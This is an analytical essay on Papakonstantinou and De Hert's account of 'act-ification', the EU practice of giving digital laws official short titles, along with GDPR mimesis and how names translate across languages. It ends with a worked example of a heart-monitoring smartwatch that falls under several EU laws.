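# Papakonstantinou and De Hert on "act-ification" in EU digital lawmaking

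## What "act-ification" means

"Act-ification" is a term for the European Union's practice of giving its digital laws official names, such as "Digital Services Act" or "Data Act". Most EU laws have no official name, only a number and a description that is often several lines long, and the people who work with them make up nicknames. Vagelis Papakonstantinou, a professor of law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), coined the term in January 2021. He then developed it with Paul De Hert, a professor in the same faculty and an associate professor at Tilburg University.

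In *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022), Papakonstantinou and De Hert discuss act-ification alongside two other habits they see in recent EU lawmaking. They use "GDPR mimesis" for new laws that copy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, and "regulatory brutality" for EU law that imposes whole new legal systems on member states with little regard for how they fit national law. Their worries about consistency concern these two habits. They mostly approve of act-ification, which concerns what laws are called.

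### Regulations, directives and "acts"

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU institutions five instruments: regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national implementing laws. A directive binds member states to a result and takes effect mainly through the national laws they pass to achieve it.

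"Act" is not on that list, but it appears in Article 289 in the phrase "legislative acts". The Prague legal scholar Magdaléna Svobodová explains in *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union* (2024) that the phrase covers the regulations, directives and decisions that the institutions adopt through the legislative procedure. In that procedure the European Commission normally makes a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt it. So "act" is a generic word in the Treaty, and a directive can be a legislative act just as a regulation can. Older uses add to the confusion, since the Single European Act, for example, is a treaty. The Digital Services Act is legally a regulation like any other.

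Its name sits in one particular part of its title. The EU's style guide prescribes five elements for the title of every law, and a sixth is optional. The AI Act, whose title European Sources Online's record *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces, has all six:

| Part of the title | In the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Type of law | Regulation |
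| Number | (EU) 2024/1689 |
| Institutions | of the European Parliament and of the Council |
| Date of signature | of 13 June 2024 |
| Subject matter | laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence, then a list of the six regulations and three directives it amends |
| Short title (optional) | (Artificial Intelligence Act) |

EU drafters call the first five elements together the "full title" and the subject matter alone the "title proper". Act-ification happens in the last element, the short title. The Joint Practical Guide, the drafting manual of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, allows short titles but discourages them.

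### From a blog post to a book

Papakonstantinou introduced the idea alone in a European Law Blog post of 26 January 2021, titled "The 'act-ification' of EU law: The (long-overdue) move towards 'eponymous' EU legislation". "Eponymous" here describes a law with its own name, as opposed to an "anonymous" one with only a number. According to LSTS, the VUB research group on law, science, technology and society, the Commission's then-recent drafts of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act prompted the post, which discussed a trend among EU lawmakers towards "acts" or at least named legislation.

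De Hert joined Papakonstantinou for the follow-up, *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, which the European Law Blog published on 1 April 2021. They explained that the earlier comment had dealt with the titles of the new initiatives and that they now wanted to look at the content. Their second joint post, on 8 July 2021, was the first to put act-ification, GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality together in a title. A footnote in the 2022 article swaps day and month, dating the two joint posts to 4 January and 7 August, though the web addresses in the same footnote contain the correct dates. The January date would put the follow-up three weeks before the comment it follows.

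The article appeared in the journal *Technology and Regulation* on 21 May 2022. Routledge published a book with the same main title, *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, on 19 March 2024. In the article, Papakonstantinou and De Hert ask readers not to take any of the three labels literally. The labels began as names for blog posts, and the authors kept them because readers understood almost immediately what they referred to.

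### The definition and its hard cases

In their analysis, Papakonstantinou and De Hert treat laws as eponymous only if they "formally and officially carry a name in their title". The name must appear in brackets next to the description of the subject matter. A short, plain title does not qualify, and neither does a nickname, however often officials use it.

They applied this test to their own earlier blog post and withdrew two of its examples, the Commission's 2020 proposals for a regulation on serious cross-border threats to health and for a directive on the resilience of critical entities. Both have simple wording, but neither has a name in brackets.

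Several familiar laws have no official name in their titles. Everyone, including the Commission, calls the EU's 2016 law on the security of network and information systems the NIS Directive, but those words are not in its title. The directive on police use of personal data, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR, has no official name either, although the GDPR does. The title of a 2019 regulation on a pan-European personal pension product includes "(PEPP)" in brackets, but this only abbreviates the product, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert treat the regulation as a missed chance to name a law. Official names did exist before 2020, but they were rare. The e-commerce directive of 2000 has one, since its title ends "('Directive on electronic commerce')".

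Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not fully settle what "act-ification" covers. Their test includes any official name, but the word itself points only to "act". They call "act" the clear winner over "law" and describe "Regulation", as in the GDPR, as its only competitor. The GDPR is therefore an instance of act-ification if the term covers any official name, but a rival to it if the term covers only "act".

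The choice between the narrow and broad readings also affects which languages act-ification reached, because the EU publishes its laws in 24 languages. Ellen Heinemann (2022), in *"Act" – Remarks on Short Titles of EU Legislation*, compared the versions and found that the final text of the Data Governance Act is an "akt" in Polish and a "Rechtsakt" (legal act) in German, but a "règlement" in French and a "Reglamento" in Spanish, the ordinary words for a regulation. On the narrow reading, act-ification therefore did not reach the French and Spanish versions of that law, whereas on the broad reading it reached every language, since each version has a short title. The broad reading fits Papakonstantinou and De Hert's stated test better. On that reading, act-ification means giving digital laws official short titles, which usually contain "Act".

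Act-ification does not concern how many laws the EU passes or whether it should merge them. The word only happens to resemble "codification", the EU's term for replacing a law and its amendments with one new law of the same substance. The article's account of act-ification does not contrast acts with codes, and "long-overdue", in the title of the January post, is praise. Filip Křepelka's *Several Acts and One Law* (2022) points to the Schengen Borders Code and the Visa Code, two EU regulations whose official bracketed names include the word "Code". Both would pass Papakonstantinou and De Hert's test for an eponymous law, so "Act" and "Code" are not alternatives as names.

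### Did nearly every new digital law get a name?

Papakonstantinou and De Hert claim that the practice became dominant in 2020, and that the only exception among the Commission's new digital instruments was its proposal for NIS 2, the successor to the NIS Directive. They add that the practice seems to be confined to technology.

Their sample cannot support the first claim. The article relies on six main instruments: the AI Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Cybersecurity Act and the Data Act. It occasionally uses the NIS Directive as an alternative. Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede that the selection is "highly selective, if not arbitrary". Because all six main instruments already had official names when they were chosen, the sample can show what such names look like but not how many laws went without one.

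Papakonstantinou and De Hert could have found a second exception. In 2020, the year of the NIS 2 proposal, the Commission also proposed a regulation on the IT security of banks, insurers and investment firms. People call it the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, and the European Parliament's summary *Digital finance* uses that name in its heading. But the law's official title mentions only digital operational resilience for the financial sector and the regulations it amends. The proposal's title, as European Sources Online lists it, had no short title either. DORA sets requirements for the security of network and information systems, as NIS 2 does, so it would be a weak defence to say that DORA is financial law, a field in which the authors found few official names.

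NIS 2 stopped being an exception in December 2022, seven months after the article appeared, when Parliament and the Council adopted the directive with the short title that the proposal had lacked. Its full title now ends with "(NIS 2 Directive)", according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022).

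The Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of products with digital elements, followed the same pattern. Papakonstantinou and De Hert, writing before the Commission had published a draft, expected it to be another Act. As Svobodová noted, the proposal published later in 2022 did not have the name in its title. The name was added only in the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), in EUR-Lex.

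A law can also lose its name before it is adopted. The Commission proposed the "Net Zero Industry Act" in 2023 with the name in brackets, and the heading of the European Parliament's legislative file, *Framework of measures for strengthening Europe's net-zero technology products manufacturing ecosystem*, still includes it. The adopted law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1735* (2024) in EUR-Lex, has no short title.

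| Law | Short title in the proposal | Short title in the adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Health Law | none (2013) | 'Animal Health Law' (2016) |
| European Climate Law | European Climate Law (2020) | 'European Climate Law' (2021) |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | none (2020) | none (2022) |
| NIS 2 | none (2020) | NIS 2 Directive (2022) |
| AI Act | Artificial Intelligence Act (2021) | Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) |
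| Cyber Resilience Act | none (2022) | Cyber Resilience Act (2024) |
| Net-Zero Industry Act | Net Zero Industry Act (2023) | none (2024) |

Whether a law has an official name therefore depends on whether one looks at the proposal or the adopted text. Papakonstantinou and De Hert's first claim concerns what the Commission proposed, so NIS 2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act all count against it. Of the three, only DORA counts against it as adopted. "Nearly all" fairly describes the large digital regulations that the Commission proposed between late 2020 and early 2022, but "single exception" is wrong.

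Every law or proposal in Svobodová's list with "Act" in its short title is a regulation. Papakonstantinou and De Hert also made a broader observation, which has held up less well: in practice, the EU names its regulations and leaves its directives nameless, perhaps because lawmakers think of regulations as the real laws. The e-commerce directive was already an awkward case, and more followed within two years of the article, including NIS 2, the Commission's 2022 proposal for an "AI Liability Directive", and its 2023 proposal for a "Soil Monitoring Law", which is also a directive.

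### Is the practice peculiar to technology?

The authors make their second claim cautiously. They do not pretend to know every field of EU law, and they say only that recent laws elsewhere are "not so frequently named, if at all". As evidence, they cite a few laws without official names from banking and finance, consumer protection and energy. The energy example is weak because it is a technical code on electricity emergencies that the Commission adopted by itself. It is therefore not a legislative act, and nobody would expect it to be given a name like the Digital Services Act.

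Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite a law that counts against the claim. The title of EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1119* (2021), which commits the EU to climate neutrality by 2050, ends with "('European Climate Law')". They mention it to show that "law" is a possible alternative to "act", but leave it out when they discuss fields other than technology. They also cite, for a different purpose, a 2007 regulation on agricultural markets whose title contains "(Single CMO Regulation)". The Animal Health Law of 2016 is another counterexample. Its name was added late, and Heinemann traces it to a compromise that the Latvian presidency of the Council proposed in April 2015, after Parliament and Council had disagreed over the title.

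Official names are therefore neither new nor exclusive to technology, but they are most common there. Svobodová's list of adopted or proposed "Acts" as of January 2024 has eleven entries, nine of which deal with digital matters, broadly defined to include chips and gigabit networks. The other two concern media freedom and net-zero industry. The three "Laws" she lists all concern animals, climate or soil. The choice of drafting department may partly explain this pattern. Heinemann points out that the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology drafted all five "Act" proposals of 2020 to early 2022, while the climate department drafted the European Climate Law. She adds that official short titles remain an exception in EU legislation as a whole.

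### The list since January 2024

All six of the "Acts" that Svobodová listed as proposals are now law. *A Dataset of EU Legal and Policy Instruments for the Digital World* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025), an inventory from the Brussels think tank CEPS, records them as enacted. It also records several enacted Acts that were not on her list: the Cyber Resilience Act, the Cyber Solidarity Act, the Critical Raw Materials Act, and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act.

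The same inventory shows ten more "Acts" that the Commission had proposed or planned by July 2025:

- on digital subjects: the Digital Networks Act, the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Quantum Act and the Digital Fairness Act
- on research, industry and space: the European Innovation Act, the European Research Area Act, the Advanced Materials Act, the European Biotech Act, the Circular Economy Act and the EU Space Act

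These are everyday names, and DORA and the Net-Zero Industry Act show that such names can differ from official titles. The names are better evidence of how the Commission and the people around it now talk. They now use "act" for subjects outside technology, such as the circular economy, but not for every digital law. The inventory also includes a Political Advertising Regulation, a Platform Work Directive and a European Health Data Space.

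The most recent addition has an official name without the word "Act". On 8 July 2026 Parliament and Council signed a regulation that amends the AI Act and two other regulations to simplify the AI rules. Its title, in the *Official Journal of the European Union*'s text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ends "(Digital Omnibus on AI)". "Omnibus" is the usual word for a law that changes several others at once. The regulation is a digital law and passes the authors' test for an eponymous law, so it falls outside act-ification only on the narrow reading, which requires the word "Act".

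## Why the EU names its laws, and whether the names help

Papakonstantinou and De Hert defend act-ification as a way of making law accessible. They argue that people can rely on a law only if they know it exists and can refer to it. Hardly anyone outside a small circle of experts remembers the numbers of laws, so "GDPR" is more useful to most people than "Regulation 2016/679". They accept that this matters little for a technical law aimed at one industry, and much more for a law that governs large parts of everyday life.

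Papakonstantinou and De Hert write that before the GDPR, the EU mostly used directives for digital matters, so people met the rules through national laws. Europeans knew data protection by the names of their own countries' laws, not by that of the 1995 directive behind them. The GDPR applies directly, and people learned its name even though every member state still has its own data protection law. Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect people to learn the names of the newer regulations too, so they think those names should be memorable.

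Papakonstantinou and De Hert believe that any European recognises an "act" as a law, whatever the national term may be. Avoiding "Regulation" also means people don't have to learn how a regulation differs from a directive. They predict that once all the new laws apply, there will be "a new European public space for the regulation of digital technologies". Debate about digital rules would move from the national to the European level, and the general public could follow it.

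Papakonstantinou and De Hert overstate one premise, that every digital field whose directive the EU had recently revised had moved to a regulation. The revised cybersecurity law, NIS 2, is still a directive, and privacy in electronic communications had only a draft regulation. Svobodová also finds that most of the Acts are new laws that replace no directive. This does little to weaken the argument, since new laws need names as much as revised ones do, but it means that the account of public attention moving from national laws to EU law fits data protection better than it fits most of the Acts.

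The predicted effect is also a lot to expect from a name. Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite the legal scholar Mariachiara Tallacchini, who found that European efforts to involve the public mostly used specialised language, with no concern for ordinary citizens. Someone who can name the AI Act still faces more than a hundred articles written in that kind of language.

### Do official names make laws better known?

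The main evidence that the names help is in a footnote, where Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite a 2019 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion surveys, in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR. This figure does not isolate the effect of an official name, because the GDPR also brought large potential fines, many emails from companies and wide press coverage, any of which could have made it known.

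People may not know the GDPR by its official name. Its short title is "General Data Protection Regulation", without the abbreviation. Germans often say "DSGVO", which Heinemann points out is not official either. Poles say "RODO", and Czechs use the English "GDPR", according to Křepelka. So the EU's most famous named law owes at least part of its fame to nicknames. Its official name also contains "Regulation", the word that Papakonstantinou and De Hert would rather keep away from the public.

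Other laws, such as the NIS Directive, became known without an official name. The Habitats Directive, a 1992 nature conservation law, has different unofficial names in English and German ("FFH-Richtlinie"). Svobodová notes that in 2023 *Le Monde* and Czech public television both reported on an EU nature restoration "law", using the ordinary French and Czech words for a statute, although the proposal had no short title. These cases show that a law does not need an official name, though one may still be useful. The NIS Directive is weak evidence against the usefulness of official names, because "NIS" circulates mainly among specialists, who could have managed with the number.

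In 2014, inspired by American laws such as the Dodd-Frank Act, the European Parliament proposed naming EU laws after the politicians who negotiated them. According to Heinemann, Parliament first wanted the names in the official titles, which would have required the Council's consent, but settled for suggesting them in its own resolutions. It did this for six laws, beginning in 2015 with "the Leichtfried-Lupi Directive" on the weights and dimensions of commercial vehicles, and for none after 2016. This suggests that an institution cannot make a name popular by announcing it, though it is not a fair test of short titles because the names never reached the official titles.

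Křepelka agrees with Papakonstantinou that short names help the public become familiar with EU law. He adds that people will shorten long titles anyway, in different ways, and that an official name settles which version to use. This more modest benefit is easier to defend than the claim about awareness, which would need a comparison between laws of similar reach and publicity, some with official names and some without. The Eurobarometer figure can't provide that comparison because it covers only one law.

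### The drafting manual's objection

The EU's own drafting manual, the *Joint Practical Guide*, discourages short titles. According to point 8.4, they are less useful in the EU than elsewhere because EU laws already have numbers, and referring to laws by short title risks inaccuracy and incoherence. Drafters should therefore use them only where this "significantly aids the reader's understanding". Point 8.5 is stricter about names in the title itself, which drafters should avoid because they make the title more cumbersome and leave unclear whether later laws should use the name. Drafters of a later law who want a shorthand should define one in brackets in that law's text.

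Papakonstantinou and De Hert have several replies:

- American federal laws have numbers too, and Americans still give them short titles.
- A short title can hardly be what makes an EU title cumbersome when the title must also include the institutions and any laws it amends.
- Whether later laws should use the name is a trivial matter compared with helping readers, a benefit that the Guide's drafters themselves acknowledge.
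- The Guide's own example of a short title, "Single CMO Regulation", stands in the full title of that law, exactly where point 8.5 says it should not.

The second reply is the most convincing. The AI Act's name adds three words to a title that already lists nine other laws. But the Guide does contain two justifications, the numbering system and the risk to coherence, though it does not explain the second. Papakonstantinou and De Hert therefore go too far when they say it contains none. Coherence can also be an argument for official names, because later laws that each define their own shorthand can easily end up with different ones for the same text, and a single official name would prevent that.

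The institutions still publish the advice but do not follow it. The October 2023 edition of the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Joint Handbook* (2023), a companion manual for laws adopted by the ordinary legislative procedure, annexes the Guide in its 2014 version. By the time that edition appeared, Parliament and Council had already adopted the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Chips Act, all with names in their titles. The foreword describes the Handbook as a "toolbox" that does not bind the political bodies, which helps to explain how practice can differ from the advice.

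A small rewrite of points 8.4 and 8.5 could specify which laws deserve a name, who chooses it and whether later laws must use it. *A legislative reform for the EU* (UCL Europe Blog, 2024) proposes a much larger reform of how the EU explains its laws. It would put the citizen at the centre of legislative communication, with a working group in the European Parliament's legal affairs committee to keep the subject under review.

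### "Act" in other languages

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's weakest claim is that any European understands "act" to mean a law. "Act" is the usual name for a statute in English, but many other languages have no equivalent. Křepelka sorts the translations into three groups. Some languages use a word related to the Latin one, such as the Czech "akt". Others use their word for a regulation, and others use their word for a national statute, as in the Spanish "Ley de Datos" for the Data Act.

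The AI Act shows how unstable the choice is. Heinemann lists the names in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the versions in the Official Journal show what became of them:

| Language | 2021 proposal | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Artificial Intelligence Act | Artificial Intelligence Act |
| French | législation sur l'intelligence artificielle ("legislation") | règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ("regulation") |
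| German | Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz ("statute") | Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz ("regulation") |
| Spanish | Ley de inteligencia artificial ("statute") | Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial ("regulation") |
| Polish | akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji ("legal act") | akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji ("legal act") |

The French, German and Spanish titles therefore use the word that "Act" was meant to avoid. The Polish titles use "akt", but the Polish word for a statute is "ustawa". Svobodová makes the same point about Czech and Slovak, where "akt" is a neutral term for a legal act. The word for a statute, "zákon", appears in none of these short titles.

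The names are not consistent within a single language either. In German, the Cybersecurity Act is a "Rechtsakt", the Digital Services Act a "Gesetz" and the AI Act a "Verordnung". Guideline 6 of the Joint Practical Guide requires drafters to use the same term for the same concept as far as possible, but German uses three nouns for the English word "Act".

The EU's lawyer-linguists, who check that all the language versions of a law match, anticipated this problem. Heinemann reports that their interinstitutional working group opposes "act" because some official languages lack a suitable equivalent. Where a law has a short title, the group prefers "Regulation" or "Directive". Most of the changes in the table match that preference, although English kept "Act".

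Papakonstantinou and De Hert could answer that people across Europe will use the English name, as Czechs do with "GDPR". That is plausible because English dominates EU lawmaking. Křepelka cites Commission figures showing that more than 90 per cent of the pages sent for translation in 2021 were in English. But a name that works because everyone borrows it from English does not bypass national legal cultures in the way Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe. The translation problem counts against the word "Act" but not against naming laws, since "règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle" is still far easier to remember than a number.

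### Names that hide the type of law

Svobodová objects that "Act" and "Law" disguise what kind of instrument a text is. Her main example is the Soil Monitoring Law, a directive whose name suggests rules that bind people directly. Because it is a directive, a landowner would normally have to look at the national law that implements it to know what to do.

The name "European Climate Law" can also mislead readers into expecting rules that apply to them. The law is a regulation, but it sets obligations for EU bodies and member states, and Svobodová finds its wording typical of a directive. Křepelka notes that it imposes no obligations on individuals.

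Papakonstantinou and De Hert see an advantage in short names that hide whether a law is a regulation or a directive, since people should not need to understand EU instruments to talk about EU law. This works for public debate but less well for the first step of their argument, that people need names to rely on the law. Someone who wants to rely on a directive usually needs the national law too, and they will look in the wrong place if the name hides this. The harm is limited because the full title still begins with "Regulation" or "Directive", although a short title is meant to let people skip the full one.

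The lawyer-linguists' preference would address both this objection and the translation problem. "NIS 2 Directive" is short and official, and it identifies the type of law. "Artificial Intelligence Regulation" would have been about as memorable as "Artificial Intelligence Act", so the accessibility argument supports official names much better than the word "Act".

### Why the EU started using "Act"

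Papakonstantinou and De Hert see the names as a sign of "new-found confidence". In their account, the EU legislator used to follow the member states on technology and now leads them. They make the same claim about GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality, and the description of their 2024 book repeats it. Their reasoning is circular, because they infer the confidence from the same three habits they use it to explain. They also link the trend to the Commission that took office in late 2019, although the previous Commission had proposed the Cybersecurity Act in 2017.

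Heinemann's explanation is less dramatic. She thinks the Commission's digital department, which drafted the later Acts, probably copied the pattern from its own Cybersecurity Act. Her best evidence is the Data Governance Act. The proposal's subject matter, "on European data governance", was hardly longer than the short title, so the name did little to help the reader. She suspects the department wanted a name that was easy to quote and matched its other proposals. But a drafting habit does not explain everything, because the whole Commission had to approve each proposal, and Parliament and Council could have removed the names.

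In Svobodová's view, the EU names its laws in the style of American and British statutes because it wants other countries to copy them. Many of the Acts already bind foreign companies. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, for example, apply wherever the provider is established, as long as its users are in the EU. She connects this with the 2019 programme of Ursula von der Leyen, then candidate for Commission president, who wanted Europe to lead the transition to "a new digital world". She considers any move towards a federal Europe a side effect.

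This explanation fits the Digital Services Act well, but it doesn't fit the Interoperable Europe Act, which concerns data exchange between public bodies inside the EU. The GDPR also became an international model even though it is called a regulation. Heinemann's explanation fits both the Interoperable Europe Act and the Data Governance Act well, and it requires the fewest assumptions. But all three explanations are inferred from the laws' wording, scope and timing, and all three could be true. A department may have started the habit for convenience, and its superiors may have kept it because the names sounded important.

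### The "European laws" of the Constitutional Treaty

Calling EU legislation "law" has been politically sensitive from the beginning. Heinemann quotes the legal scholars Sabino Cassese and Giacinto della Cananea, in whose view the 1957 Treaty of Rome deliberately used the understated term "regulation" because "law" would have implied a sovereign state.

The Constitutional Treaty, which the member states signed in October 2004, would have replaced the understated names "regulation" and "directive" with "European law" and "European framework law" (Article I-33). French and Dutch voters rejected the treaty in 2005. When the governments agreed in 2007 to save parts of it in what became the Lisbon Treaty, they abandoned both new terms, along with the word "Constitution" and the article on the flag and anthem.

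That history still mattered when the EU named its climate law. Heinemann describes how lawyer-linguists checked the short title in each language with possible objections to "law" in mind. The German and French versions kept the noun from the Constitutional Treaty. The Spanish and Italian versions replaced it with vaguer words for legislation, and the Estonian version switched to "regulation". "Act" avoids the sensitive word in English, but translation can bring it back. The German and Spanish proposals for the AI Act used "Gesetz" and "Ley", the nouns that the Constitutional Treaty would have used.

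Křepelka wants to revive the treaty's terms. In the early decades, national and European executives made regulations and directives, so it was accurate to give them names that suggested executive rules. Today the directly elected European Parliament adopts the most important ones jointly with the Council, which makes them statutes in substance. Yet the French and German words for a regulation, "règlement" and "Verordnung", still typically mean a rule made by the executive. Křepelka argues that calling these texts laws would be honest and would strengthen their legitimacy. Svobodová supports the change and adds that journalists already call them laws.

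Papakonstantinou and De Hert's proposal would solve two problems that short titles create. The treaties would fix one term in each language, and the word "framework" would identify directives. However, they want laws to be easier to remember, and "European Law 2024/1689" is no more memorable than the present number, so each law would still need its own name.

It would also require a change to the treaties, which Křepelka admits is not expected soon. He found no objection to the new terms among the politicians and experts who drafted the Constitutional Treaty, or in the scholarly literature. Svobodová, however, says that the words "Constitution" and "laws", among other things, irritated some politicians and citizens. If both are right, the resistance would come from the public, whom the clearer names are supposed to help.

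## The consequences foreseen for legal certainty and coherence

Papakonstantinou and De Hert worry about the content of the new laws, not their names. They fear for legal certainty, which depends on people being able to know which rules bind them and what those rules require. They also fear for coherence, or how well rules fit together in their terms, principles and institutions. They blame GDPR mimesis for problems among the EU's own laws, and regulatory brutality for problems between EU law and national law.

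### The three-part test for GDPR mimesis

According to Papakonstantinou and De Hert, a law imitates the GDPR only if it resembles it in three respects at once:

- **Definitions:** The GDPR has its own set of roles. A "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a "data subject" is the person the data describes.
- **Substance:** The GDPR combines general principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, with individual rights, such as access to one's own data. It adds tools such as impact assessments and notifications of data breaches.
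- **Institutions:** Specialised national authorities enforce the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates them.

Many unrelated laws define special terms or create an authority, which is why they insist on all three.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's clearest case is the Data Governance Act. The draft had its own roles ("data holders" and "data users"), principles for companies that arrange data sharing, limits on sending data outside the EU, national authorities and a European Data Innovation Board. They also count its notification system as a resemblance to the GDPR, although they acknowledge that the GDPR had abolished such a system. On this point, the draft was closer to the 1995 data protection directive.

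The roles are harder to match than Papakonstantinou and De Hert suggest. Their April 2021 post on the European Law Blog paired data holders with data subjects and data users with controllers, but their 2022 article did the opposite. The adopted Data Governance Act rules out the post's match for data holders, because it defines a data holder as an organisation, or a person who is not the data subject for the data in question. The article's match for data users is not much better, since a data user is someone entitled to use the data, often a company, and not the person the data describes. If the same roles can be matched in opposite ways, almost any law with several roles could pass this part of the test.

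Papakonstantinou and De Hert also changed their minds about the Digital Services Act. In the post, they found "not a trace" of the data protection model in it. In the article, they found that its institutions imitate that model: national Digital Services Coordinators, a European board, and a procedure resembling the GDPR's "one-stop shop", in which one national authority leads on cross-border cases. Both judgements concern the Commission's proposal of December 2020, so it was their assessment that changed. They call this "partial" GDPR mimesis, although under the article's own rule a match in only one of three respects is not mimesis at all.

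Papakonstantinou and De Hert suggest that the EU copies the GDPR mainly in laws that protect individuals. They say the Digital Services Act does not resemble the GDPR because it builds on the e-commerce directive of 2000. Their suggestion fits the AI Act but not the Data Governance Act, which, as their own post reports, the Commission announced as a way "to boost data sharing".

### Does the AI Act come from product-safety law?

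Papakonstantinou and De Hert saw the GDPR's roles repeated in the draft AI Act of April 2021. The "provider" of an AI system made the decisions, importers and distributors were intermediaries, and "users" were passive recipients. They also pointed to the draft's principle of accountability, registration system, national supervisory authorities and European AI Board.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, instead trace much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety, which provides a common framework for laws on goods such as toys and lifts. Under these laws, a manufacturer checks that its product meets the legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, then marks it "CE" and may sell it across the EU. The draft applied this procedure to high-risk AI systems and also took its main enforcers, the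 market surveillance authorities, from product law.

This account also explains the roles better. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the draft's "users" were the organisations operating an AI system, such as a public authority that scores citizens. Users therefore did not correspond to data subjects, who in this example are the citizens. The adopted text calls users "deployers", which makes the difference clearer.

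Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer the product-safety view in a footnote, arguing that product-safety law has no principle of accountability, no requirement that authorities be "impartial and objective", and nothing like the AI Board. The Board is their best evidence, while accountability is weaker because product-safety law already makes manufacturers show that their products comply.

The adopted Act kept this structure. Kaminski (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes the Act as a product-safety regime at its core. De Hert has since acknowledged this too. *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* (De Hert and Hajduk, 2024) uses the Act's product-safety character to explain why member states have some freedom in organising their AI authorities. But the final text moved closer to the GDPR in one respect, because Articles 85 and 86 let people complain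 to an authority and obtain explanations of certain decisions. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the result a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, which describes the Act better than GDPR mimesis does.

### The predicted harms

Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect four harms from GDPR mimesis. One company could hold several legal roles. Its duties under different laws could overlap, as security duties already did under the GDPR and the NIS Directive. The number of public agencies would grow. And people who know the GDPR would expect a new agency to hear their complaints and fine offenders, even if it lacked the power.

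In their 2021 post, Papakonstantinou and De Hert thought imitation of institutions could do the most damage. They compared the European Data Protection Board, which can take binding decisions, with the similarly named European Data Innovation Board, which is only an expert group. They worried less about similar definitions, which might be unavoidable, and similar substance, which might give people continuous protection.

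Papakonstantinou and De Hert's example of multiple roles is a company that is a "controller" or "processor" under the GDPR, a "data holder" under the Data Governance Act and a "developer" under the AI Act. The Commission's draft AI Act had no "developer" role. The term is left over from the 2021 post, which predated the draft and relied on a European Parliament resolution.

Imitation may not be the cause of this problem. If new laws copied the GDPR's definitions exactly, "controller" would mean the same thing in each of them, and companies would have fewer terms to learn. The problem comes from laws that set up similar structures but use different terms. More faithful copying could therefore improve coherence, at least where the laws deal with the same activity.

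Papakonstantinou and De Hert support their case with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller required rules to be, among other things, reasonably clear, free of contradictions, fairly constant and possible to obey. Multiple roles can make the law less clear. Overlapping duties are contradictory only if obeying one means breaking another, and a company can often satisfy both with the same measure. The worry about public expectations, which they raise straight after citing Fuller, fits his list least well, because a law that creates a weak agency can still be clear about what the agency may do.

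### An example: a smartwatch that detects heart disorders

Take a company that sells a smartwatch in the EU. The watch uses AI to detect irregular heart rhythms, and the company stores the readings on its own servers. At least four EU laws apply to it:

| Law | Role of the company | Role of the wearer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | controller | data subject | have a legal ground for using health data; give the wearer access to it |
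| Medical Devices Regulation (2017) | manufacturer | user | show that the device is safe and performs as intended |
| AI Act | provider | affected person | manage risks; check the quality of training data; allow human oversight |
| Data Act | data holder | user | give the wearer the watch's data; pass it to others at the wearer's request |

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical devices with AI meet these conditions, and software that detects heart disorders normally would. The company must then comply with both the AI Act and the device rules. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable, and *Digital Omnibus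 on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the date the duties start to apply to devices like this one.

Suppose the software misses many irregular rhythms in women because the company trained it mostly on men. The device rules already require the company to deal with this, since the watch does not perform as intended for women. From August 2028, the AI Act's rules on training data will cover the same defect. A wrong reading in a wearer's records may also breach the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. These duties do not contradict each other, since retraining the software would help with all of them, but the company has to work out which rules apply and prove compliance under each.

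The terms are also confusing because the acts define them differently. The wearer is the "user" under the Data Act, but in the draft AI Act "user" meant the organisation operating the system. The Data Act also defines "data holder" differently from the Data Governance Act as adopted in 2022.

The fear of ever more agencies is less convincing here. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the draft AI Act relied on existing authorities for products already covered by safety law. The adopted Act does the same by default, so the authority for medical devices would normally handle the watch's AI as well. The company would still deal with a data protection authority and whichever body enforces the Data Act.

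Taylor Wessing advises companies to build the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality management system and device documentation. The Commission will also be able to limit AI Act duties that duplicate the device rules. The EU went further for machinery and moved it out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime because applying both laws might produce overlaps, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

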